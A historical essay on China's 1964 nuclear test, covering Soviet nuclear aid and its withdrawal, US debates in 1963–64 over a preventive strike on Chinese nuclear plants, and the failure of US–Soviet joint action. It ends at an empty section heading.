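# China's 1964 Nuclear Test and the Limits of US–Soviet Stabilization

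## What did China's 1964 test place outside the US–Soviet framework?

On 16 October 1964 the People's Republic of China exploded its first atomic bomb at Lop Nur, a desert test site in the far western region of Xinjiang. China became the fifth nuclear power, after the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952) and France (1960). By then China had fallen out with the Soviet Union, its former ally and teacher, and the United States did not recognize its government. The test came two years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and while both were trying to make another such crisis less likely.

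In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow for use in emergencies. That August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. Their diplomats had also begun to discuss non-proliferation, an agreement to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. These arrangements, and the channels and habits that grew up around them, formed a bilateral framework for managing nuclear danger. The framework depended on Washington and Moscow each restraining its own allies, so that an agreement between the two would cover nearly every nuclear weapon in the world. It made no provision for a third party, a state that could upset their agreement without having joined it. American officials knew that China was the weak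 point. Late in 1963 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, attributed 95 percent of the American interest in a non-proliferation agreement to China, according to records that Burr (2014) collected in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*.

### Two routes to a bomb, and three terms

A fission bomb needs several kilograms of a metal such as uranium-235 or plutonium. When neutrons split atoms of the metal, those atoms release more neutrons, which split others in a rapid chain reaction throughout the piece. Designing the bomb is difficult, but for most programs the slow and expensive part is getting enough of either metal.

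Fewer than one in a hundred atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. A gaseous diffusion plant raises that share by pumping uranium hexafluoride gas through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly faster, so the share rises a little at each stage until the plant produces highly enriched uranium, about 90 percent uranium-235. Plutonium, the other bomb material, is made in a reactor when some of the ordinary uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Chemists then separate it from the spent fuel. A simple bomb needs much less plutonium than uranium, and all four earlier nuclear powers had begun with plutonium. American analysts assumed that China would too, as Burr and Richelson (2000) recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

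States that own nuclear weapons use them mainly for deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening to strike back. In extended deterrence, a nuclear power promises to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if need be. This promise is often called a nuclear umbrella, and an ally under it depends on another government's willingness to risk its own cities. China had such a promise for a time. When the Chinese leader Mao Zedong visited Moscow early in 1950, Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet test, and the alliance treaty of that year obliged each country to help the other against invasion "with all means at its disposal". In *Between Aid and Restriction*, which draws on Chinese and Russian archives, Shen and Xia (2012) conclude that the visit left Mao more determined to have a Chinese bomb.

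A country that is developing a nuclear bomb but does not yet have one risks a preventive attack, in which a rival strikes to stop it from gaining the capability later. This differs from striking first to forestall an attack believed to be imminent. The plants that make bomb material are the obvious targets because they are large, few and slow to build.

### Mao's decision and Soviet help

Mao called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, and around the same time his party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who knew about rockets and nuclear energy. China decided to build a weapon during the first Taiwan Strait crisis. In September 1954 it began shelling Jinmen (Quemoy), an island just off the mainland that the Chinese Nationalists still held after losing the civil war and retreating to Taiwan. The United States backed the Nationalists and threatened China with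 nuclear attack. On 15 January 1955, Mao and other party leaders heard reports from geologists who had found uranium in China and from the physicist Qian Sanqiang, and approved a weapons program. Mao welcomed Soviet help but told the meeting that China could also succeed alone.

Mao did not expect to match American nuclear strength, but according to Burr and Richelson, he believed that even a few weapons would raise China's standing. In April 1956 he told the party's Politburo, in a remark Burr quotes, "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing."

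The Soviet Union helped reluctantly at first. When Mao brought up nuclear weapons in October 1954, Nikita Khrushchev, then fighting to succeed Stalin, was caught off guard. He answered that Soviet weapons already protected China and that the money would be better spent on the civilian economy, then offered a small research reactor. Over the next three years, Soviet specialists helped China prospect for uranium and build the reactor and a particle accelerator near Beijing, while Chinese physicists trained at a joint institute in Dubna, outside Moscow. This work was nominally peaceful, but Mao saw it as groundwork for a bomb.

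Weapons became part of the bargain in 1957. That June, Khrushchev defeated a group of rivals in the Soviet leadership, and Mao promptly took his side. In an agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, a first supply of uranium hexafluoride, and help with missiles. One earlier historian attributed this generosity to Khrushchev's romantic belief in world revolution. Shen and Xia read it as repayment for Mao's support. Their evidence is mostly the timing, which is striking. A Chinese request that got no answer in June got a favorable one in July.

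Even then, Soviet experts helping China could lecture only on a 1951 bomb design, and each could cover only the part they had worked on. Some were so afraid of leaking secrets that they repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers.

### The withdrawal

Historians differ over what turned Khrushchev against the arrangement. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, points to Mao's recklessness, above all his willingness to contemplate a war that killed half of humanity if socialism won the other half. Mao had told communist leaders this in Moscow in November 1957. But Soviet equipment and instructors kept arriving for most of a year after that speech, so his words alone can hardly explain the change. Shen and Xia put more weight on August 1958, when China shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow. As China's ally, the Soviet Union could have been drawn into war with the United States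 over an operation it had not known about.

A smaller quarrel over an American Sidewinder missile made matters worse. A Nationalist aircraft had fired the missile, which landed in China without exploding, and Soviet engineers were eager to examine it. The Chinese stalled for months, then handed it over badly reassembled and without its heat-seeking sensor. Soviet officials stalled in turn over the model bomb. They asked for a special storeroom, then judged it insecure, while the bomb sat under guard in sealed railway cars.

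In a letter of 20 June 1959, Soviet leaders formally refused to give China a sample bomb (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959). They cited their test-ban talks with the United States and Britain in Geneva, which Western governments might wreck if they learned of such a transfer. They also worried that once a ban was in force, a Chinese test could give the West grounds to accuse the Soviet Union of destroying it. The letter ended with a pledge of extended deterrence, under which Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp in a war.

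The Geneva talks were probably only part of the reason, given everything else that had gone wrong between the two governments. But four years before the Limited Test Ban Treaty, Soviet leaders already expected the West to hold them responsible for a Chinese bomb, and they asked China to rely on the Soviet bomb while they negotiated.

Despite the letter, Moscow offered to keep helping China's nuclear industry and to reconsider the question of the bomb in about two years. But relations worsened, and by 23 August 1960 the last Soviet experts in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. Only nine of the 30 nuclear projects the Soviet Union had promised were complete. The Chinese code-named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. A secretary at the Soviet embassy later called the refusal a blunder, because it came too late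 to stop the program and left Moscow without leverage over it.

### Lanzhou, Baotou and Jiuquan

The withdrawal also settled which kind of bomb China would build first. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang 2017), in which Harvard nuclear physicist Hui Zhang reconstructs the sequence from Chinese publications, shows how much of it was improvised. The delegation that went to Moscow in April 1956 had planned to use plutonium because uranium enrichment was too expensive and used too much electricity. During the talks, its members decided that China needed an enrichment plant after all and asked for one. The Soviets were surprised, but two days later they agreed to supply diffusion equipment they had just retired. China nearly dropped the plant during a financial crisis but eventually kept a smaller version.

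Construction of the plant near Lanzhou, on the Yellow River in northwest China, began in spring 1958. When Soviet help started to fail in 1959, the ministry in charge sped up the work so that its engineers could learn as much as possible before the Soviet experts left. The main building was ready that December. The reactor meant to produce China's plutonium, at Jiuquan in the Gobi Desert, had barely got beyond its foundations, and the ministry suspended work on it to give Lanzhou priority.

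The Lanzhou plant still had nothing to enrich, because Moscow had refused to share the process for making uranium hexafluoride. An institute outside Beijing worked out a simplified method and used two stoves, each two meters high, to produce 18.5 tons of the compound by October 1963. A larger conversion plant at Jiuquan then took over. Another plant, at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, was meant to make uranium tetrafluoride, the material used to produce the hexafluoride.

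On 14 January 1964 Lanzhou began producing uranium enriched to 90 percent, and in May a workshop at Jiuquan shaped the first bomb core. The reactor at Jiuquan did not start up until October 1966, two years after the test.

Shen and Xia hold that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and the Soviet diffusion equipment at Lanzhou supports their view. They also think that the withdrawal of Soviet help slowed the work and may have hardened Mao's resolve. By 1960, withholding help could still delay a Chinese bomb but could no longer prevent one.

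### The test and the position it created

China's first nuclear device exploded on top of a 102-meter tower at three in the afternoon on 16 October 1964. It was an implosion design, in which a surrounding layer of ordinary explosive squeezes the uranium core until a runaway chain reaction begins. The yield was about 22 kilotons of TNT, close to that of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. China did not yet have a usable weapon, and it first tested a bomb dropped from an aircraft in May 1965. On the day of the 1964 test, the government issued a statement attacking the Limited Test Ban Treaty and pledging never to use nuclear weapons first. Khrushchev was no longer in office to respond, because his colleagues had removed him two days earlier.

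By then the Sino-Soviet split, the dispute between the two communist powers, was about much more than the bomb. Khrushchev had denounced Stalin in 1956 and argued that communist and capitalist states could coexist peacefully, and Mao came to reject both positions. Until the late 1950s China publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals while pursuing its own weapon, as the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* notes. By October 1961 the chief of the Chinese general staff was declaring that no test ban would "cheat" China out of a nuclear arsenal. When Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba a year later, Mao used editorials in the *People's Daily* to attack the settlement with Washington. The Soviet party complained in *On the Struggle for the Solidarity of the International Communist Movement* that Chinese press and radio were urging Soviet citizens to fight their own Central Committee.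 *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* (2009) lists the Soviet refusal of nuclear help among the most important causes of the conflict. The refusal was also a result of the conflict, since distrust over Taiwan preceded the refusal.

Britain and France also had nuclear weapons, but neither alarmed the superpowers as China did. Britain had helped negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty and was buying American missiles for its submarines. French President Charles de Gaulle, however, refused to sign the treaty and left France's seat empty at the disarmament conference in Geneva, so France was formally outside the framework, much as China was. But France belonged to the American-led NATO alliance, and its bombers had Soviet targets. Washington did not have to plan for a French attack on its allies, and Moscow could count French bombs as part of the Western total.

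Neither superpower could count China's bomb as part of its own side. China's 1950 alliance treaty with the Soviet Union was still formally in force, but Moscow could no longer speak for Beijing. China had fought the United States in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and since the second Taiwan Strait crisis in 1958 it had faced American nuclear weapons on Taiwan. Beijing was also isolated partly by Washington's choice, because the United States recognized the Nationalists as the government of China. The Nationalists held the country's seat at the United Nations and had even signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in China's name. The government that ran the mainland had no hotline to Washington or Moscow and no seat at the Geneva disarmament talks, and its only regular contact with Washington was through meetings between ambassadors in Warsaw. Its atmospheric test came fourteen months after the superpowers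 and Britain had agreed to stop such tests, but it broke no agreement that Beijing had signed.

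## Why did the United States not attack China's nuclear program?

From early 1963 until after the Chinese test, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear plants, and for part of that time they planned for it. They knew of only a few plants, and China could not strike the United States itself. But an attack would have delayed the program by only a few years, Moscow refused to take part, and Lyndon Johnson, who was president by the time of the decision, did not want a war with China. American intelligence had also misread the Chinese program so badly that the raid plans centered on the wrong plant.

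### Kennedy's question and LeMay's answer

President John F. Kennedy worried about a Chinese bomb from his first year in office. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s. At first his officials looked for ways to reduce the impact of a test. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's chief planner, proposed encouraging India to test a bomb before China did, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to spread nuclear weapons to one country to offset them in another. A year later Rusk approved a propaganda campaign to persuade Asian audiences that China's program was running late and that the United States was far stronger. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes a covert part of the campaign, in which the CIA would write articles for foreign newspapers to print without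 naming the source.

On January 10, 1963, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director, John McCone, that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would upset world politics so much that it would be "intolerable". Bundy said the United States should be ready to take "some form of action" unless the Chinese agreed to stop their nuclear program.

Kennedy feared a handful of Chinese bombs more than the large Soviet arsenal because he thought the prospect of destruction would restrain the Soviets but not the Chinese. He told a French minister this after the Cuban crisis, saying that the Chinese set a lower value on human life and would sacrifice hundreds of millions of their own people. The historian Jonathan Hunt, in *Learning to Love the Nuclear Pariah*, sees racial prejudice in this belief, though Mao's talk of surviving a nuclear war seemed to support it.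 Anyone who held this belief would expect little from deterrence against China, which left preventing it from getting the bomb.

In February 1963 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how the United States might persuade, press or force China to accept a nuclear test ban. Their reply of 29 April began with inducements such as trade, food aid and seats in international organizations. It then listed propaganda, blockade, sabotage or invasion by the Nationalists, and a South Korean attack on North Korea to put pressure on China's border. The most extreme options were bombing the nuclear plants with conventional weapons and using a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target.

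Curtis LeMay, the Air Force general who signed the reply as acting chairman, had urged Kennedy to bomb Cuba six months earlier, but he was cautious about China and called overt military force "unrealistic". The Chinese might sign a test ban under duress and then break it. If the United States attacked alone, it would risk retaliation and a wider war, and have trouble justifying the attack to other countries. LeMay thought that Soviet cooperation, or at least consent, might determine whether China escalated or quickly surrendered. The Chiefs doubted that Moscow would give it.

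Kennedy still kept returning to the idea. William Foster, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled in 1964 that the president would think aloud about an "anonymous airplane" that could take out the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them. At a White House meeting on 21 June 1963, Foster himself said that if Washington and Moscow got together, the Chinese could be handled, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his diary. State Department editors cut it from the official record, according to *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), on the blog Unredacted.

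### A raid from Taiwan and a plan from the Pentagon

Khrushchev showed no interest in joint action when an American envoy raised China with him in July 1963. Officials in Washington then considered what the United States could do without him. On 31 July William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear plants with conventional weapons and delay the program as long as possible.

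The Nationalists proposed another way to attack the program, a commando raid on the nuclear plants. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, who ran Taiwan's security services and was the son of its leader Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington as McCone's guest to seek American transport and technical help for the raid. McGeorge Bundy told him that the United States was "very interested" in anything that might slow the Chinese program, but that such measures needed careful study. Bundy also warned against actions that could start a major war or push Beijing back toward Moscow.

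Kennedy met Chiang on 11 September and asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, and whether the Chinese would shoot them down on the way. Chiang answered that CIA officials had told him the day before that the operation was feasible. Kennedy had heard similar assurances before the Bay of Pigs, the disastrous 1961 landing of CIA-trained exiles in Cuba, and he asked for better intelligence about conditions on the mainland before anyone acted. A few days later, Chiang and McCone agreed to set up a joint group to study raids by Nationalist teams. The top authorities on both sides would have to approve any operation.

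Stewart Alsop, a columnist with good contacts in the White House, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that autumn that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China by whatever means necessary. He thought this would be technically easy and need only a "few rather small bangs".

Planning an attack was difficult because the planners did not know whether the reactor they believed they had found at Baotou was running. A working reactor would have been off limits, presumably because bombing it could scatter radioactive material. In the fall of 1963 the Nationalists, under American direction, tried and failed to fly a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over Baotou with an infrared camera that could detect heat. Burr found in records released later that in early November Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was unhappy with a draft air plan. On 18 November Taylor sent his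 colleagues a paper on unconventional warfare against the Chinese program.

The work went on after Kennedy's assassination four days later. In mid-December the Joint Chiefs finished the plan that William Bundy had asked for in July. It called for an air campaign too large to pass off as an accident or the work of an anonymous airplane. Because it required so many bombing sorties, the Chiefs suggested looking at a nuclear attack on the same plants. Burr and Richelson judge that civilian officials certainly ignored this suggestion. Bundy wrote on 13 December that he was not sure anything was "really feasible", and proposed that the covert operations committee take up the question.

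### Robert Johnson's two studies

Until then hardly anyone had asked how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, had been working on that question since 1962. He finished a draft of more than 200 pages in June 1963 and circulated a version half as long in October, after consulting officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies.

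Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the foreseeable future. American bombers and missiles could reach China, while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. If China used a nuclear weapon first, it would invite its own destruction, and even a major conventional attack on a neighbor might give Washington a reason to destroy China's small nuclear force on the ground. China's leaders would know this and had generally avoided large military risks, so Johnson expected them to keep their bombs to deter an attack on Chinese territory. Walt Rostow, who headed the council, added that wanting to preserve such a small force might make them more careful.

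Johnson thought the serious danger was political. Fear might lead neighboring governments to accommodate Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington, and some, especially India, might want their own bombs. He recommended a modest response in which the United States would reassure its friends, keep enough conventional forces nearby to answer Chinese probes without nuclear weapons, and react calmly to the test to avoid inflating its importance.

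Analysts at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, and in the State Department's intelligence bureau had also predicted that a nuclear China would be cautious. The Institute for Defense Analyses, working for the Pentagon, had warned in 1962 that China might escalate a conflict as far as using nuclear weapons. But Johnson's version reached senior policymakers. Rusk liked it, and Robert Komer of the White House staff told McGeorge Bundy that if China was going to stay cautious, there was less reason to attack it.

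Rostow then promised Rusk a study of the attack itself, which he also assigned to Johnson. Burr and Richelson had to reconstruct it from summaries, but the full text is now public. In *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Johnson (1964) considered four ways to carry out an attack.

| Method | What Johnson thought it could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American air attack with conventional bombs | Put the known plants out of action | Only a heavy attack would force China to rebuild from scratch |
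| Nationalist air attack | Very little | The Nationalists lacked the bombers, and American help would be obvious |
| Attack by agents inside China | Nothing | The United States had no such agents |
| Nationalist sabotage team dropped by air | With about 100 men, overrun one plant and damage it | The team could not fully destroy the plant and would probably die there |

Johnson estimated that even a successful attack would stop the Chinese program for only "perhaps four to five years". The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again, against better defenses. Lasting damage would require destroying the research laboratories too, and probably killing the scientists and engineers. He thought such an attack would be even harder to justify, and aerial photographs could not show which buildings were laboratories.

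He also doubted that the Americans knew what to hit. They had identified what they took to be a plutonium reactor at Baotou and the unfinished enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but two other areas might contain plutonium facilities. Reactors were small enough to miss even after satellites had photographed the whole country. If China tested a bomb after the raid, the United States would have suffered the full political consequences of an attack without preventing the test. After a sabotage raid, the Chinese might also keep quiet and repair the outside of a damaged building, so that American photographs would not show whether the reactor inside still worked.

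China might also retaliate against Taiwan. Washington could then strike back and widen the war, or hold back and damage its relations with the Nationalists, who would have been attacked because of an American operation. Johnson did not expect the Soviet Union to fight over a conventional attack limited to the nuclear plants, but he was equally sure that Moscow would not say so in advance.

Johnson stressed the political damage most. American officials were already telling Asians that the Chinese bomb would matter little, so they could hardly justify bombing China to prevent it. Beijing would call the attack a racist attempt to keep nonwhite countries militarily inferior forever, and others would believe it. Johnson considered whether arms control agreements could justify an attack. The nuclear powers would first have to agree not to spread the bomb and to stop producing material for it, and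 then agree on penalties for outsiders. France would probably refuse, and the Soviet Union would not accept terms aimed at China alone. Even if every government agreed to economic sanctions, that would not mean they had agreed to an American bombing raid. By the time anyone had negotiated all this, China would have tested its bomb and joined France as an accepted nuclear power.

Johnson made an exception only for a major Chinese attack across a border, such as one against South Korea, India or Taiwan. The United States could then bomb the nuclear plants as part of its response. Chinese support for guerrillas in Vietnam did not meet that standard. He thought the covert raid was the least bad form of attack, but preferred to save it, too, for a response to a major cross-border attack.

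### The decision of 15 September 1964

At a White House staff meeting in April 1964, two of the president's advisers, McGeorge Bundy and his aide Michael Forrestal, complained that a paper by Rostow based on Johnson's work "defused the issue too much". Rusk nevertheless put a short summary in President Johnson's evening reading on 1 May, including the conclusion that preventive attack was undesirable except in response to major Chinese aggression.

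The administration settled the question in September, after satellite photographs revealed a test tower at Lop Nur. Early that month William Bundy, now at the State Department, suggested that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help the Chinese prepare and give them an excuse for building the bomb. On 15 September Rusk, McGeorge Bundy, McCone and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara met over lunch at the State Department and decided that letting China test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open an attack on the plants if the United States and China were already at war, as well as joint steps with the Soviet Union, from a warning to a preventive attack. The president approved these decisions the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss joint action.

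Rusk, at least, had stopped thinking about prevention. McCone (1964) wrote in *Memorandum for the Record* that when the four men discussed sending a U-2 over Lop Nur to find out how soon China would test, Rusk said the date made no difference to policy because he knew a test was inevitable. When Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations, raised the subject of an attack that month, White House staff told him "to keep his mouth shut".

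President Johnson was seven weeks from an election, running as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater, a hawkish Republican senator. He had joked to a reporter that Goldwater and "Red China" must not get the bomb at the same time. An attack on China would have wrecked that campaign. But Burr and Richelson hesitate to treat the election as decisive, because Johnson also approved a new approach to Moscow that might have led to an attack if the Soviets had agreed. Johnson may, however, have expected them to refuse.

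Vietnam probably mattered more than the election, because it shaped Johnson's choices long afterward. He wanted to keep South Vietnam from falling without bringing China into the war, as had happened in Korea, and when he escalated in 1965 he avoided steps that could provoke Beijing. Some of his advisers saw the war as an opportunity to attack China's nuclear program, but Johnson did not act on it. On 2 November 1964, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was the greater long-term threat, and that it would be worth hitting the nuclear plants if heavy bombing of North Vietnam began.

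The title of The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson nearly all the credit for the decision not to attack, which is too much. The presidential library's copy of his April study has no marks to suggest that the president or McGeorge Bundy read it, and Bundy was still attracted to force. LeMay had also reached much the same verdict on unilateral attack a year earlier. But the advisers' decision of 15 September closely matches the summary that Rusk had sent to the White House in May, and after the studies anyone who favored an attack had to answer a detailed case against it. Kennedy never faced such a case. He spoke of an intolerable threat before anyone had analyzed it properly, and he died before the study of the attack was finished.

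This makes it hard to say how far the two presidents differed. Burr and Richelson conclude that Kennedy was plainly the more militant, and his words support them. But Kennedy also doubted that the commandos would reach Baotou, and he never had to choose between acting alone and letting the test go ahead. Johnson made that choice after the Soviets had rebuffed the United States more than once.

### The wrong bomb and the wrong plant

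American analysts assumed that China would build a plutonium bomb, so they based their forecasts on when it would have a reactor to make the plutonium. In December 1960, with no evidence of such a reactor, they guessed that the first might start up in late 1961 and that a test would most likely follow in 1963. In March 1963, a U-2 flown by a Nationalist pilot photographed the complex at Baotou, which had elaborate security and looked like a French plutonium plant. The analysts concluded that they had found the reactor, but the building they identified was part of a factory for nuclear fuel and uranium tetrafluoride.

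US officials knew about the uranium plant at Lanzhou but dismissed it. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated from photographs that the building could hold about 1,800 of the compressor stages that push uranium gas through barriers to enrich it, but producing weapons-grade uranium took about 4,000. Yet Lanzhou was only months from producing enough for a bomb. Chiang Kai-shek's intelligence service believed the plant was active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have listened.

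These mistakes led US intelligence to predict the wrong date for the test. On 26 August 1964, the CIA and other agencies reported that the Lop Nur site could be ready in two months. But they believed that the Baotou reactor had started up early that year and that China would need 18 to 24 months from then to produce plutonium and build a device. That put the test in mid-1965 at the earliest. To explain why China would have a finished test tower but no bomb, the analysts suggested that it might have started construction early because Lop Nur was so remote.

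Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, drew the opposite conclusion from the test tower. He argued that the Chinese would not have built it unless a test was near, and he had seen a report that China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the president of Mali to expect one in October. Two outside nuclear experts, the brothers Albert and Richard Latter, told the CIA that it was wrong to assume China would use plutonium. McCone departed from his staff's forecast and told NATO governments in mid-September that China would test within sixty days. On 29 September the State Department announced that a test could come at any time, partly to make the event less dramatic. On 15 October, the day before China's test, CIA scientists abandoned the August forecast and predicted a test within six to eight months.

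Air Force planes collected debris from the explosion, and on 20 October Seaborg told the cabinet that the bomb contained uranium-235. American intelligence officers could not work out where the uranium had come from. They suspected that the Lanzhou plant had not been running long enough to produce it, but found it hard to believe that the Soviets would have supplied it. In December a U-2 with infrared equipment confirmed that Lanzhou was operating.

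### What a raid would have achieved

The chance of success, the completeness of the target list and the length of the delay all affected what an attack could achieve. A simple estimate multiplies them:

expected delay = s × c × d

The expected delay from an attack is s × c × d, where s is the chance that it destroys its target plants, c is the chance that China has no other plant able to supply material for a bomb, and d is the delay if both conditions hold. Here d is 4.5 years, the midpoint of Johnson's four to five years. The other numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose a sabotage team has an even chance of wrecking Baotou, and a planner in 1963 sees a 40 percent chance that China has no other source of bomb material. The expected delay is 0.5 × 0.4 × 4.5, or about eleven months. For an American air attack on both Baotou and Lanzhou, suppose a 90 percent chance of destroying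 the plants and a 60 percent chance that no others exist. The expected delay is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 4.5, or roughly two years and five months.

The raid Kennedy discussed with Chiang looks much worse in light of what actually happened. Lanzhou was enriching the uranium and already getting its uranium gas from elsewhere, so c for a raid on Baotou alone was zero. By this reckoning, even if several hundred commandos had reached Baotou and destroyed everything there, they would not have delayed the first test, though they might have hampered later production. The raid would also have warned Beijing to put more guards and guns around Lanzhou.

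Bombing Lanzhou would have hurt China's nuclear program, but only if it happened early. Workers at Jiuquan had shaped the core of the first bomb by May 1964. If the advisers had chosen on 15 September to destroy both plants, the attack would have been too late to stop the October test, though it could have cut off the uranium for later bombs. Destroying Lanzhou would also have gained the United States less than a full four or five years. The plutonium reactor at Jiuquan started up in October 1966, even though the Chinese had earlier put it aside to finish Lanzhou, and they would have had strong reason to finish it sooner if Lanzhou had been destroyed. The United States first identified that reactor in photographs in 1964. A long delay would have required bombing the reactor too, and probably a second round of attacks a few years later.

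### Rathjens's dissent

Officials in Washington continued to debate an attack after the test. Nine days before the test, the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs had predicted that by 1980 a serious conflict with China could kill 100 million Americans. On Taiwan, a shaken Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack on the nuclear plants before China could put its bombs on aircraft or missiles. The most careful case for reconsidering an attack came in a paper by George Rathjens, an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He was on the staff assisting a presidential committee on the spread of nuclear weapons, though Burr, in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, could not establish whether the committee had requested the paper.

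In *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, dated 14 December 1964, Rathjens (1964) criticized Johnson's reliance on relative strength. The United States would remain far stronger than China for decades, but Rathjens thought nuclear weapons had made it possible for a poor country to do unacceptable damage to a rich one with a small arsenal. He also thought Americans would probably care more about losing their two or three largest cities than China's leaders would about losing theirs. A few Chinese bombs might therefore make Washington hesitate to use nuclear weapons in an Asian war, although he conceded that it was unlikely to use them anyway for political reasons. He complained, too, that Johnson had given no weight to the possibility that destroying the Chinese program would persuade India and others not to build their own bombs.

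Rathjens was right about the vulnerability of cities, and Johnson's comparison of total strength does not rebut this. But Rathjens expected China to need more than ten years before it could threaten them. An attack that set China back by four or five years would have postponed the danger without removing it, and the United States would then have faced an angrier China. A short delay fits Rathjens's argument about other countries better, because India was weighing its choices at the time. Johnson had not ignored this argument as completely as Rathjens implied. In a June 1964 memorandum, he listed the effect on India, and possibly Japan, among the main advantages of an attack, but judged that the disadvantages were greater.

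Rathjens wrote that further study of an attack, or at least of raising it with Moscow, "may be warranted", but he did not recommend bombing. The committee left military action out of its January 1965 report. That spring, Navy officers worried that China would soon have submarines able to fire missiles at Hawaii or the West Coast. They proposed to State Department officials that the United States sink the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

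### Was it only talk?

In 1988 the historian Gordon Chang published the first documented account of Kennedy's interest in attacking China's nuclear plants. That same year, McGeorge Bundy dismissed that interest as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson reviewed the records the government had released by 2000 and agreed with Chang.

Bundy was wrong about the planning. The Joint Chiefs spent months on an air attack at the Pentagon's request, the CIA agreed to study commando raids with Taiwan, and Robert Johnson had to write a top-secret paper on an option that senior officials were still considering. Bundy was also describing events in which he took part. He carried Kennedy's wishes to McCone, discussed raids with Chiang, and twice approached the Soviet ambassador. Early in 1964 he wrote "I'm for it" on a memorandum about preventive action, though he may have meant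 only that he wanted more analysis.

His denial of "real intent" is harder to refute. Burr and Richelson found no order to attack and no sign that either president had set a date. Kennedy's musings about anonymous airplanes could have been the start of a policy or a way of venting frustration, and he questioned Chiang as if looking for reasons to be careful. Important records are still missing, including those of the planning group with Taiwan. The closest thing to an operation in the released documents is the failed U-2 flight over Baotou to look for heat from a plutonium reactor that was not there.

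## Why did Washington and Moscow never act together against China?

The United States and the Soviet Union each sought the other's help against China, but at different times. In 1963 and 1964 American officials tried to interest Soviet leaders in stopping the Chinese bomb, but the Soviets would not discuss it. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet official asked how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear plants. A year later Soviet arms negotiators proposed cooperation against "provocative attack" by third parties. By then President Richard Nixon wanted better relations with Beijing, and his administration did not pursue either idea.

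### A test ban aimed at China

Kennedy first brought up the Chinese bomb with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest. On 22 January 1963, Kennedy told the National Security Council that "our primary purpose" in the test ban negotiations with the Soviets was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. Burr and Richelson also quote his opinion that a treaty without China would "not be very meaningful". He expected the Chinese to be America's main opponents from the late 1960s onward, and he thought the Russians were as eager as he was to use the treaty to put pressure on China.

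The treaty could put pressure on China even if Beijing refused to sign. If almost every other government gave up testing, China would have to defy all of them to explode a bomb, and the superpowers could claim to be upholding a general rule. W. Averell Harriman, who had been ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War, took the idea further in a letter to Kennedy the next day. The Soviets feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and Harriman thought they were right to. He proposed a single understanding covering both Germany and China, based on a test ban and a non-proliferation agreement. "Together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", he wrote, by threatening to destroy the plants if necessary. His talks with Soviet diplomats had given him the impression that they also thought a test ban could be used against China.

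In an April 1963 study, the Joint Chiefs also favored joint measures, partly because they assumed Moscow had more influence in Beijing than Washington did. Burr and Richelson think the Chiefs did not understand how deep the Sino-Soviet split had become.

Kennedy's plan was also circular, because the test ban was supposed to restrain China, but Rusk and Kennedy both indicated that it would not survive a Chinese test. Rusk told Japan's foreign minister in December 1962 that such a test would "destroy" a test ban, and Kennedy told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in June 1963 that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. By late July Kennedy expected less of the treaty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, the United States would not withdraw just because China announced that it would not sign.

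### The German obstacle

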